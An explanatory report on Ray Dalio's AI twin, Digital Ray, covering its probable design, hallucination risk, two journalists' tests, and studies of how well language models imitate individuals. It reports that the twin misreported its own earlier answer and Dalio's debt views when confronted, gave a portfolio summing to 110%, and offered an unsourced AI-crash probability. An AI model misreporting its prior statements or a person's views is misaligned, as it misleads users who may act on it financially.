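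The firm Dalio built on written rules now reports that written instructions fall short, but that result may not carry over to Digital Ray. Whether a document is relevant to an investor is a narrow question, and an expert can mark thousands of examples as right or wrong. There is no comparable set of right answers for a conversation about whether to leave a job. Dalio has also spent far longer than most experts trying to put his reasoning into words, so instructions may capture more of his judgement than they would of someone else's.

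### Which methods does Digital Ray probably use?

The public facts fit the idea that Digital Ray combines all three methods, but this is an inference, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

Digital Ray almost certainly has a system prompt, because nearly every commercial chatbot has one. Its behaviour is also consistent with having one. When Fortune's reporter asked about Dalio's private life, it steered the conversation back to careers or economics. It told Krasnova, in legalistic wording, that it would not discuss specific "countries, companies, individuals, investment opportunities or products", but it had already discussed an individual, Warsh, and later discussed several countries at length. An instruction that the model follows unevenly would produce that pattern, but fine-tuning or a separate filter could too.

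The twin very likely uses some form of retrieval. A language model on its own has no information about events after its training ended, yet the twin could discuss recent events, and Fortune describes an algorithm that gathers new material. Retraining the model after every Dalio interview would be slow and expensive, while adding the interview to a store of documents takes very little time. The option that lets the twin "get to know" users probably works similarly, by saving facts about a person and supplying them to the model in later conversations.

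The case for fine-tuning is the weakest. Dalio and the press often say that the twin is "trained" on his work, but people use that word loosely for any system with access to someone's documents. His answers to the public's questions would be equally useful as training examples or as passages for retrieval, and his hand-checked answers also fit both methods.

The Dalio Family Office's *Senior AI Scientist*, an undated advertisement for a job in Abu Dhabi, shows that Dalio's staff work with all these techniques. The scientist would design systems that use retrieval, write prompts and oversee projects from training and fine-tuning to release. The advertisement also mentions agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, and systems that handle more than text. It doesn't mention Digital Ray, and the family office could want the same skills for its investments.

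The advertisement lists VR OpCo as the company, and VR OPCO LTD publishes the DigitalRay iPhone app. This match ties the app to Dalio's family office, unless two unrelated companies share an unusual name. The app is therefore much more likely to be official, and VR OpCo is at least as strong a candidate as PRIOS for the company that makes the twin.

The underlying model is unknown. Salin, one user, wrote that the twin was built on GPT technology, which would normally mean one of OpenAI's models, but IBTimes UK mentions no source for his claim. He may have heard it from Dalio's team, or he may have assumed it, since many people call any chatbot "GPT". The developers may also have changed models since he tried it. It is at least plausible that they adapted an existing model, because building a competitive one from scratch would cost far more than a product like this needs.

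If the model's name were public, outsiders would know roughly when its general knowledge ends and how often it makes things up in published tests. They would also know whether users' conversations pass through a second company's computers.

### Does it hallucinate?

Dalio says the twin "doesn't hallucinate". If he means it never makes anything up, the claim is almost certainly false, because none of the usual ways of building a twin can guarantee that. But it could well make things up less often than an ordinary chatbot asked to imitate him.

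A store of Dalio's own documents helps because a language model picks words that are likely to follow the text it is given. When that text includes his remark about 15%, "15%" is far more likely to come next than any other figure, whereas without the remark several figures may be about equally likely. A carefully chosen store also leaves out rumours and misquotations found on the open internet.

But the model still generates the answer word by word, and nothing forces it to keep to the passage. It can combine parts of two passages into a view Dalio never held. The risk is greatest when the store doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a user asks how much gold Dalio owned in 1995, and he never said. The program will still find the closest passages, perhaps about gold in general, and the model may invent a plausible memory from them. Answering as "I" makes this more likely to mislead, because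 people expect a man to remember his own investments.

Developers can set a minimum score for retrieved passages and have the twin say it has no record when no passage meets it. A high minimum will make the twin refuse many questions it could have answered, while a low one will let through more made-up answers. The twin's vagueness with Krasnova may partly result from such caution. Vague answers are hard to prove wrong, so a developer can reduce hallucinations by making the twin less useful.

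The twin can misreport Dalio without inventing anything. When Fortune's reporter showed it direct quotations in which Dalio warned of a debt crisis, it kept to a milder view. Having the right source text in the conversation did not correct its answer. One of the portfolios it drew up for Krasnova added up to 110%, a mistake that no collection of Dalio's writings would prevent.

These two cases don't show how often the twin goes wrong, and neither would a run of good answers. If one answer in a hundred contained an invention, and errors occurred independently, a tester as thorough as Krasnova would have about a 49% chance of finding none in 70 answers. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred, someone would have to check about 300 randomly chosen answers against Dalio's real views and find no inventions. Dalio already checks answers by hand, so his team may have the records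 to do this, but he has published no count of the answers checked or the errors found.

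## What happened when journalists questioned it?

Dalio has not published test results for Digital Ray, so the best evidence of how it behaves comes from two reporters. Eleanor Pringle of Fortune questioned it for an hour in November 2025, and Krasnova of Oninvest spent almost two weeks with it early in 2026. Both asked mostly about markets and the economy, subjects on which Dalio rates the twin lower than on life and work. A disappointing answer can still be faithful to Dalio, because he might have dodged the same question.

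### An hour with Fortune

Pringle pressed the twin for stocks to buy and then for stocks to avoid, and it named none. She didn't fault it for this, since human economists and analysts tend to refuse too. It was willing to discuss general investing principles, and she called the conversation "delightful".

The twin seems to have matched Dalio's own views most closely on careers. It advised young people in the current job market to work on "the ability to adapt and learn continuously". Dalio said much the same on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in July 2026. According to a Chinese summary of that interview, 格隆汇's *达利欧最新访谈* (2026), he expects the most adaptable people, rather than the cleverest, to do best.

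Pringle also asked how to become a billionaire. The twin advised thinking for yourself about what you want, what is true and what to do about it, then finding the one big obstacle in your way and dealing with it. Both pieces of advice closely follow rules in *Principles*, so the answer is faithful, but anyone who has read the book would learn nothing new from it.

The questioning about government debt went worse. Dalio has warned about this debt for years. In July 2025 he said that bond and currency markets had not yet priced in an "economic heart attack" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Ray Dalio warns investors to allocate 15% of their portfolio to gold*, 2025). He means that interest payments build up like plaque in an artery until they squeeze out other spending. In September he told a forum in Singapore that the US is unable to cut back (Bloomberg, *Ray Dalio Says US Monetary Order Is at Risk as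 Debt Mounts*, 2025). He has also described politicians in both parties as reluctant to deal with the problem.

The twin said politicians would avert a debt crisis. Pringle then showed it Dalio's own warnings. It replied, "I didn't explicitly state that I don't think there will be a debt crisis", then called a crisis possible but "certainly not inevitable". When she asked whether future governments would act, it said it expected the state of the debt to force "some form of action".

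The twin and Dalio disagreed mainly about politicians, whom the twin trusted to act and Dalio did not. A person can warn of a heart attack without thinking it inevitable, and usually does so in the hope of preventing it. Even on politicians, "some form of action" would fit Dalio's view if the action came only after lenders had lost confidence. The twin's denial is hard to judge because Fortune paraphrases its first answer instead of quoting it. If Pringle's paraphrase is accurate, the twin misreported both its own earlier answer and Dalio's opinion.

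The twin's answer mentioned "higher interest costs and reduced fiscal flexibility", which could come from any finance ministry's annual report, whereas Dalio talks about plaque and heart attacks. The answer reads like the general opinion of economists put into the first person, although Dalio promotes the twin as an alternative to such opinion. Retrieval may have missed the right passages, or the model's original training may have outweighed them.

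The difference could cost a user money, for example someone with half their savings in long-term government bonds who asks the twin whether to keep them. *Ray Dalio says investors should take heed of the 1970s* (Pringle, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Dalio said he favoured more gold than usual because he doesn't like debt assets, including government debt. A twin that expects politicians to solve the problem would leave out Dalio's main reason for selling.

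### Two weeks with Oninvest

Krasnova got access to the twin at the end of January 2026, just after gold had fallen by $1,000 in a few days. She began with questions about the news. The twin turned each one into a discussion of "big cycles", Dalio's theory that debt, politics and the balance of power between countries move together in swings of about 80 years. It explained why forecasting is difficult, then moved on to how an investor could prepare for anything. When she asked about Kevin Warsh, it treated the head of the Federal Reserve as one small part of a large economic machine.

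One journalist asked Digital Ray whether its answers would always be so boring. It declined to give her personalised advice or comment on particular investments, and presented this caution as a way to help her understand the subject more deeply.

Some of this is a fair imitation. Dalio does talk about machines and cycles, and he advises people against trading on what he or anyone else says about the news. But the twin was vaguer about gold than Dalio, who also gives figures. In October 2025 he had recommended putting about 15% of a portfolio in gold, which a person asking about a crash in the gold price would presumably want to hear.

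Krasnova then tried more structured requests. She asked for a table of countries that might face a major crisis, with causes and dates, and got a list of familiar problems, such as political polarisation in the US and China's shift towards consumer spending. She got a better answer when she asked for a conflict between major powers that market prices did not yet reflect. The twin chose the restrictions on AI chips between the US and China, arguing that both governments were putting national security ahead of economic gain and that most investors were unprepared for the results. It suggested dividing money between safe places, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and faster-growing but riskier ones, such as India and Vietnam. When she asked which technology industry other than AI was undervalued, it gave a direct answer, green energy.

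Her longest line of questioning, more than 70 questions, was about portfolios. When she described a danger and asked how to invest for it, the twin gave percentages for specific countries and products, which it had earlier declined to discuss.

| Scenario | Allocation, as Krasnova reports it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "End of Paradigm": heavy government debt, money printing and conflict between countries break the old financial rules | Cash 20%, gold 20%, alternatives such as real estate and infrastructure 30%, shares 30%, bitcoin 10% | 110% |
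| Stagflation: a weak economy with inflation above 7% | Commodities 30%, inflation-linked bonds 20%, shares 20%, gold 20%, bitcoin 10% | 100% |
| Geopolitical fragmentation: the world market splits into US and Chinese blocs | US assets 30%, China 30%, India 20%, gold, other precious metals and bitcoin together 20% | 100% |
| The dollar loses value over ten years | Inflation-protected US government bonds 30%, gold 25%, the rest not reported | 55% |

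A user with $100,000 could not follow the first portfolio because its parts add up to $110,000. Scaling every part down in proportion would leave about 18% in gold and 9% in bitcoin, but another reading is possible, such as taking the money for bitcoin out of the cash portion.

There is a small chance that the mistake is in the article. Krasnova describes the shares as 10% "for each sector" and lists healthcare, consumer staples and technology. If 10% covered healthcare and staples together, the total would be 100%. But she clearly didn't read it that way, because she says the portfolio had no room left for bitcoin and later gives the share of stocks as 30%. The total was therefore more likely 110%.

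The arithmetic in the stagflation portfolio is sound, and so is some of the reasoning. Ordinary bonds often offset losses on shares, because the interest-rate cuts that usually follow a downturn raise bond prices. But high inflation can hurt both at once. The twin gave this as its reason for holding fewer shares, and it chose bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

It is less clear why the twin answered at all. The model may treat a scenario as a classroom exercise, and "what should I do with my savings?" as a request for advice. But a portfolio written for a scenario doesn't account for the person who asked. Krasnova mentions no age, income or debts in these requests, yet a reader could easily take the percentages as a recommendation.

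### Would Dalio have chosen these portfolios?

The twin differs most from Dalio on bitcoin, to which it allocated 10% in two portfolios. On 20 November 2025, Dalio told CNBC that he had held a small amount "forever, like 1% of my portfolios", as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Ray Dalio Reaffirms Bitcoin Skepticism, Says He Still Holds Just 1% Allocation*. In the July 2026 interview, he again put it at about 1% of his personal assets, citing regulation and technical uncertainty, according to 格隆汇. If bitcoin's price halved, an investor with $200,000 would lose $10,000 with the twin's allocation and $1,000 with Dalio's.

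Dalio may not advise others to hold what he holds. He is very rich, he bought some time ago, and he may hold bitcoin partly out of curiosity. In July 2025 he suggested 15% for gold and bitcoin together and left the split to the listener, though he said he was "strongly preferring gold". The twin's first two portfolios have 30% in the two combined, twice what he suggested.

The scenarios explain some of this. Inflation above 7% would be a good reason to hold more of anything that governments can't print. But the "End of Paradigm" scenario is hardly hypothetical for Dalio, who has been saying for some time that debt, political division and conflict abroad are ending an 80-year order. He repeated this in the July 2026 interview in which he reported holding about 1%. The twin also gave bitcoin the same round 10% in both scenarios, which suggests a default figure more than a calculation.

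Digital Ray's comments resembled Dalio's views more closely than the numbers it gave did. Krasnova found it extremely cautious about new assets, and it criticised bitcoin as volatile and lacking intrinsic value before recommending it.

The twin did better on gold. Dalio recommended holding 10% in September 2025, according to Quartz's *Ray Dalio says 'unsustainable' debt is threatening*, and about 15% a few weeks later, when he also said he would currently hold more than normal. The twin's 20% to 25% is higher, but Dalio could plausibly agree with it in scenarios of money printing, high inflation and a falling dollar.

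China is harder to judge because Dalio has given no percentage. In October 2025 he said he still liked the country but was investing "a greater amount" in the US (Semenova and Kniazhevich, 2025, *Dalio echoes Griffin in seeing gold as safer than US dollar*). He found Chinese assets relatively cheap but saw problems with moving money in and out. The twin also raised capital controls, then gave China and the US 30% each. An equal split might make sense if the world had divided into two blocs and an investor wanted a stake in both. But putting 30% in China might be a bad idea if one bloc began to freeze the other's assets, and Krasnova doesn't report that the twin mentioned this risk.

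Dalio has since become more positive about China's position. *Ray Dalio says China's ascent ushers in era of 'tribute system'* (Westin and Dufner, May 2026) reported his view that smaller countries would increasingly defer to it. Krasnova, in *China benefits from loss of confidence in the US*, adds that he expects the yuan's share of international payments to grow rapidly. The twin had told her that capital controls and distrust were holding the yuan back. She tested it months before he spoke, so it would be unfair to call that an error, but a transcript saved then would now be out of date on his opinion.

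Dalio might also have objected to the exercise itself. In the interview Krasnova describes, he advised investors not to guess how a war or a currency will turn out, and to keep one balanced allocation that can survive a mistake. A faithful twin could have said this and offered a single portfolio for all four dangers, but Digital Ray designed a new one each time.

### The forecast about AI shares

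Pringle also asked whether AI shares were in a bubble and when it might burst. The twin put the odds of a "meaningful correction" in AI shares by the end of 2026 at 65% to 75%. It compared AI with the dotcom boom and the railway boom of the 19th century, when companies borrowed heavily to build and then earned less than investors had expected. It said AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure and that their revenue was far smaller. It also mentioned "creative accounting" that kept some of this investment off their balance sheets.

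Dalio agrees about the bubble. He called the market "frothy" in October 2025 and saw "classic signs" of a bubble in July 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). But no source found shows him giving odds of 65% to 75%, and he describes a bubble as "a degree thing". The model may therefore have generated the number itself. Pringle noticed that the twin also left out what Dalio had told CNBC the week before, which was that a bubble was no reason to sell, although investors should expect low returns over the next ten years. Without that advice, someone who read the twin's forecast might well have sold.

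By early December 2026, AI shares had fallen sharply several times and partly recovered. In June, a sell-off reduced the value of chip companies by more than $1 trillion, according to Tech Times' *AI Chip Stock Selloff Erased $1 Trillion* (2026). Prices fell again in the autumn and rose in late November, and on 1 December Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) described a continuing recovery. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8% after reports that it would miss a filing deadline and that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

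Whether this makes the twin right depends on what "meaningful correction" means. Investors usually call a fall of 10% from a recent high a correction. *Nasdaq-100 Dips Into Correction As Global Chip Stocks Plunge* (Newsradio 600 KOGO, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, had one in late July. *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a brief one in late October and describes it as the first of the year, which conflicts with the July report. One may be using closing prices and the other prices during the day. Either way, the index fell 10% at least once, so by the usual definition the forecast came true.

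No report found describes the Nasdaq-100 falling 20%, the usual definition of a bear market, during 2026. The index stood at about 29,600 in mid-October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026), and at about 27,500 on 1 December, according to APA's *US-Börsen* (2026). That is a drop of 7%, though the index had been higher before mid-October and lower between the two dates. Several weeks of trading remain before the forecast expires.

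The choice of companies matters as much. The Nasdaq-100 includes firms that have little to do with AI, and those that do have moved in different directions. In the last week of July, Microsoft rose 18% while Meta fell nearly 10%, according to Lichtenberg. Oracle, which has spent heavily on data centres, fell on 4 December to its lowest price in more than three years, so anyone who bought it on the day of the forecast must have lost money by then.

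A correction in AI shares as a group doesn't have to mean a loss for investors. Suppose a fund starts at 100 when the forecast appears, climbs to 140 and then drops to 119. The forecast was right, because the fund fell 15% from its high, but an investor who sold on the first day missed a 19% gain. The forecast could be checked only if the twin had named an index, the size of the fall and the starting point. Pringle doesn't report asking for these, and the twin didn't give them.

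Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate. If a correction happens, a forecaster who said 70% looks slightly better than one who said 50%, because they gave the event 1.4 times the probability. A forecaster who said 95% looks better still, though their reasoning may have been worse. If no correction happens, the 70% forecaster can fairly reply that such forecasts should fail three times in ten.

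Judging the twin's accuracy would take many forecasts. If it made 20 unrelated forecasts at 70% and its probabilities were right, about 14 should come true, but luck could easily make it 11 or 17. A 10% fall at some point in 13 months is also not rare for technology shares, so a forecaster with no special insight might have given similar odds.

### Later tests and happier users

A limited search up to early December 2026 found no journalist's test of the version Dalio presented in April 2026. Both reporters used earlier betas, and Dalio's team could since have fixed Krasnova's complaint that the twin was too general. Neither article mentions asking an ordinary chatbot the same question, which would have shown how much Dalio's material adds, or repeating a question to see whether the answer changed. Oninvest used AI to translate Krasnova's article into English and had an editor check it, so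 her quotations from the twin may not be exact.

Both reporters also found things to like. Pringle thought the twin was reasonably aware of current events and that its answers on the AI boom broadly matched Dalio's view. Krasnova, who was much more critical, compared it to "a cautious librarian" but considered it suitable for testing ideas against Dalio's philosophy, which is close to what Dalio recommended it for in April. When she suggested that it only repeated what he had written, it replied that teaching someone to fish is better than giving them one. Dalio might well have said the same, since he wants people to arrive at their own principles.

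Ivan Salin, the AB InBev manager, gave the warmest account of using the twin, calling it "personal and impactful", according to IBTimes UK. His experience deserves some weight because helping individual users is a large part of the twin's purpose, and neither journalist brought it a real problem from work. But his account doesn't include a question and answer that others could compare with Dalio's views.

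Some of the praise comes from people who had not tried the twin. In the blog post *Digital Ray Dalio*, a writer on AI and law calls it "groundbreaking" and worth more than two years at Harvard Business School, but also mentions still waiting for access after just signing up. Dalio quotes ratings of 95% for life and work and 80% for markets from people who had used it, but he has not said how many there were or what they asked.

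## How closely can a language model reproduce one person?

Dalio says testers found Digital Ray about 95% as good as speaking with him on life and work, and about 80% as good on markets and politics. Fortune also quotes him as saying that, judging by users' ratings, people would find "both the thinking and the communications" of the twin "virtually indistinguishable" from his own.

Searches found no account of how his team arrived at these figures, who the testers were or what scale they used. Few people have had long conversations with Dalio, so most testers were probably comparing the twin with his books and interviews, or with their idea of him. Dalio had expected the figure for markets to rise, but early in 2026 Oninvest was still giving his estimates as 95% and 80%, perhaps because nobody had collected new ratings.

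### What the percentages could mean

Dalio recommended holding about 15% of a portfolio in gold. Suppose a user asks the twin whether to hold more gold, and it replies that 5% is plenty, with a clear explanation that mentions cycles and diversification. The user is pleased, and a regular reader of Dalio's posts might think the answer sounds just like him, but he would not have given it.

A rating of the twin could measure user satisfaction, similarity of style, or agreement with what Dalio would say, and the same answer can do well on two of these and fail on the third. Any user can say whether a conversation was helpful, but only someone familiar with Dalio can judge the style. To measure agreement, a tester needs Dalio's own answer to the same question, given before he sees the twin's.

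"As good as speaking with me" sounds most like a claim about satisfaction. Oninvest reports that Dalio expects the twin to surpass him eventually. It could do so in usefulness but not in fidelity, since a twin that gave better advice than Dalio would agree with him less often. "Virtually indistinguishable" is a much stronger claim because it covers both style and agreement.

### Can people who know the person tell the difference?

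In 2023 a group of philosophers published an early test of this kind, with the help of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on Dennett's writing. They then asked him and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones. Judges tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

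The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, but 98 people without that background scored close to chance.

GPT-3 is old, and a current model would probably fool the experts more often. But the test measures whether an answer could pass for Dennett's, not whether he agreed with it. An answer that contradicted his view could still fool the experts if it sounded like something he might write.

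The difference between experts and other people matters for Dalio's figures, and a newer study found a similar difference between friends and strangers. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked real and generated answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile. The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation's, while the strangers preferred one imitation's answers to the volunteer's.

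When asked whether they preferred big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. A fine-tuned imitation generated a natural reply, with the phrase "a tough one", a remark that both had their appeal and a question about the other person's opinion, but it left out the volunteer's preference. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, retrieval helped most with personal opinions, and using both worked best. The experiment covered only one person and used a small model, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a product like Digital Ray.

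Most people who try Digital Ray are closer to strangers than to friends of Dalio. They may have read *Principles* or watched a few interviews, and they could give a high rating to a twin that one of his former colleagues would find unconvincing.

Language models can now imitate a person well enough to fool some people who know that person. In blind conversations reported in *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), participants mistook a fine-tuned model with a memory system for the real person 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best version that used prompting alone.

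*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) added a comparison with human impersonators. The researchers built a machine imitation of one of the paper's authors from ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two anonymous partners about an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and tried to work out which was the author. They picked the author over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, and the machine over another friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10.

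The machine may imitate the author better than friends can, but both results could have come from guessing. Getting 13 of 20 rounds right is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The rules also discouraged personal questions, so the conversations showed more about how the author writes than about the author's opinions.

In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) argues that a score for indistinguishability is meaningless without a description of the test. The description has to specify whether the judge sees one candidate or two, whether the judge knows the person, how much questioning is allowed and what the judge has to decide. For a choice between two candidates, Brunet doubles the judge's accuracy, subtracts one and ignores any minus sign. This gives the judge's advantage over guessing, and the score is one minus that advantage. If the judge is right 65% of the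 time, the advantage is 0.30 and the imitation scores 0.70. The imitation scores 1 if the judge is right half the time.

Dalio gives none of these details. His testers also knew they were talking to the twin, and no one has reported a test in which they had to tell it apart from Dalio.

### How researchers measure agreement

Agreement is easier to measure with survey questions, because the possible answers are fixed. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, measured it for 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and views on social issues. The researchers gave each full transcript to a language model and told it to answer as the person interviewed. People and simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The simulations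 matched 69% of a person's answers, compared with about 27% for random guesses.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, though. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their earlier answers. The researchers divided the simulations' accuracy by this figure and got a normalised score of 0.85. For example, if a twin matches 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the score is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85.

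The division is reasonable, since no twin can be expected to predict a change of mind that has no particular cause. But the result is easy to misread as the share of answers that match. In this example, a twin that scores 85% still answers 32 questions in 100 differently from the person. If Dalio's 95% were a score of this kind, and he also repeated 80% of his answers, the twin would match only 76% of them.

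Much of the score also requires little information about the person. In the survey, random guesses would have scored about 33%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

A twin can also score above 100%. If a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time and no otherwise, at random, two of their answers will match in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always answers yes will match the person's answers in 80% of cases and score 118% (0.8 ÷ 0.68), because its answer never varies.

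### Why a twin can get the average right and the person wrong

Suppose five investors are asked what percentage of a portfolio should be in gold. Four answer 2, 3, 4 and 6, and Dalio answers 15. A program that predicts the group's average, 6, for everyone is off by only 3.6 points per person, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 100. But it is 9 points off for Dalio, and it predicts the same answer for him as for the investor who said 2.

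Another program might answer 6, 7, 8, 10 and 19. It is off by 4 points each time, so it looks slightly worse, but it puts all five people in the right order. Researchers measure this with correlation. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rise and fall from person to person exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used both measures in the largest test of this kind so far. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The same people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. Accuracy is one minus the average error, where the error is a fraction of the scale.

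| What the program had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model plus 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model plus all 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% the model gets with no information about the person, and random answers get 63%. The full set of answers did help to tell people apart, but the correlation was weak, at 0.2. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

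The same tendency to revert to the model's usual answer may explain why Digital Ray gave Fortune's reporter a milder view of government debt than Dalio's.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether people's answers are too random for any twin to predict them much better, using a dataset in which the same people had answered the same questions twice. It measured how far each answer was from the average answer to that question. In the gold example, Dalio's deviation would be plus 9. About 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable between the two occasions, so there was plenty for a twin to predict.

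Most of the stable part came from differences between people that varied by subject, as when someone likes gold more than most investors do but bitcoin less. Little of it came from some people giving higher answers than others to almost everything. The language model recovered only about a tenth of the subject-specific differences, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the language model.

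Fine-tuning on human answers made the twins look more realistic without making them more faithful to the people they copied. In one dataset, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the fine-tuned model recovered less of what was particular to each person than the original model did, and it was often wrong about who differed and how.

Language models also did poorly at predicting individuals' answers in other recent tests. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four models with a simple method that predicts a person's answers from demographic facts. None of the four beat that method on the General Social Survey, and on a survey of values in many countries they were about 14 to 22 percentage points worse. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) is closer to Digital Ray's situation because some of its models worked from a person's own writing.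 The models had to predict the person's answers to personality questionnaires, and many made predictions close to those they would have made for anyone. GPT-4 did better on some traits.

### Do better models and more material solve this?

Park and colleagues have since revised their study using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, with more encouraging results. They compared the simulations with the real people and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. Simulations given both the interview and the person's answers to other surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. People agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

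This is hard to reconcile fully with the results from Ahn and colleagues, who found that richer descriptions and other models helped only a little. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. In the revised study, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for working out the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, many of which had little to do with anything participants had said before. Ahn and colleagues also found that the model did much better on people's support for particular policies than on most other subjects.

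If that explanation is right, how closely a twin matches the person depends heavily on the topic. Digital Ray should do best where Dalio has stated both a view and a reason, as he has on career decisions. It should do worse on questions like whether to lend money to a brother, where his principles are relevant but consistent with many answers. An average score across both kinds of question would mostly depend on how many of each the testers asked.

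In the revised study, participants also played five short games for real money, in which they had to decide, for example, how much to share with a stranger. No prompted simulation, however much material it had, predicted their choices more closely than guessing the average for everyone. People's accounts of themselves helped a lot in predicting their attitudes but little in predicting what they would do with the money. This matters for an investor's twin like Digital Ray, which has the same kind of material, because Dalio's principles are his own account of how he decides.

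None of the participants in these studies was famous, whereas a language model's original training probably covered Dalio well. His books also contain far more text than a two-hour interview, which came to about 6,500 words. Digital Ray could therefore be much more faithful than the twins in these studies. But people consult Dalio because his views are unusual, and a twin that drifts towards the usual answers would be less faithful to him than to someone with typical views. It isn't clear from these studies which effect is larger.

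### A test that would settle it

Dalio's claim would be fairly easy to test. Someone outside his team could write 50 new questions, some on life and work and some on markets and politics. Many should cover subjects where he disagrees with most economists, because any chatbot will match him where everyone agrees.

Dalio would answer all the questions privately before seeing the twin's answers. His answers would have to stay out of the twin's documents until the test was over, and he would have to avoid discussing the questions in public, since the twin collects his interviews and posts. A few weeks later he would answer them again without looking at his first replies, to show how often his own answers agree.

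The organisers would then put the questions to Digital Ray and to an ordinary chatbot with web access, told to answer as Ray Dalio would. This comparison is essential because if the ordinary chatbot matches Dalio as often as Digital Ray does, the test has detected no benefit from his private material and hand-checking. Ahn and colleagues found six studies that had applied simulations and checked them against each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported whether a simpler method, predicting the average answer, would have done as well.

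Judges who know his work well, such as former colleagues, would see the three answers to each question in random order and pick the one they think is Dalio's. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The organisers would first trim the answers to a similar length, because the judges might otherwise look for the shortest one.

A separate group of judges would compare each machine's answer with Dalio's, without knowing which machine wrote it, and decide whether it makes the same recommendation for the same main reason. The organisers would need to set rules for borderline cases beforehand. For example, they might count 20% in gold as a match for 15%, but not 30%. Without these rules, a vague answer could match almost anything, and Digital Ray's answers to journalists were often vague.

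Suppose the twin matches Dalio on 40 of the 50 questions, or 80%. Another 50 questions would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, which Wellyanto and colleagues use for their own results, gives a range of about 67% to 89% for the true rate. That whole range is below 95%, so the result would count against the claim that the twin gives Dalio's answer 95% of the time. But if Dalio repeated 80% of his own answers, the same 40 matches would give a normalised score of 100%, with a range of about 84% to 111% even if his own consistency were known exactly.

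Fifty questions might also be too few to show that Digital Ray is better than an ordinary chatbot. Suppose Digital Ray matches Dalio on 40 questions and the chatbot matches him on 34, including 30 that both get right. Digital Ray alone would then be right on 10, and the chatbot alone on 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would still happen about 18% of the time. And if half the questions were about markets, there would be only 25 to check the 80% figure.

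With 400 matches in 500 questions, the range for the true rate would narrow to about 76% to 83%. But at five minutes a question, Dalio would need about 42 hours to answer all 500 once, compared with a little over four hours for 50.

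## Does consulting it lead to better decisions?

Dalio has published no evidence that people who consult Digital Ray make better decisions, but he has explained why working with an AI should help. In his essay *Principled Thinking and AI Need to Go Together*, he recommends the method he used at Bridgewater, in which a computer applies criteria that the investor has written down and tested. He compares the result to a chess program. The program chooses moves using the written criteria while the investor uses the criteria in their head, and the investor then compares the moves and the reasons for them.

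An investor who writes down a rule before an event can't quietly change it afterwards to fit the result. A computer applies the rule the same way in a panic as on a calm day, and can handle more complicated relationships than a person can. When the investor disagrees with the program's output, they have probably found either a gap in the rule or a mistake in their own thinking. They would not have noticed the disagreement if they had only asked for an answer.

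Dalio also writes that even the most advanced AI lacks the insight to be followed blindly, and that good criteria don't come from "simply asking an AI what to do". According to Krasnova, he advised people at a private online meeting in 2026 to use language models for discussion rather than for ready-made answers. He thought most people just want to be told what to do, without asking whether doing it will get them where they want to go.

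At the family-office summit in Singapore in October 2026, Dalio said that AI can support every stage of investing, from gathering information to carrying out trades, but that investors still need clear criteria and a game plan, according to the press release in LiveNews.co.nz. He also told them to develop their own version of AI. Digital Ray is Dalio's version, so a person who relies on it uses his criteria and may never write their own. His advice therefore supports using the twin to challenge one's own criteria, but not to replace them.

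### What a useful stress test looks like

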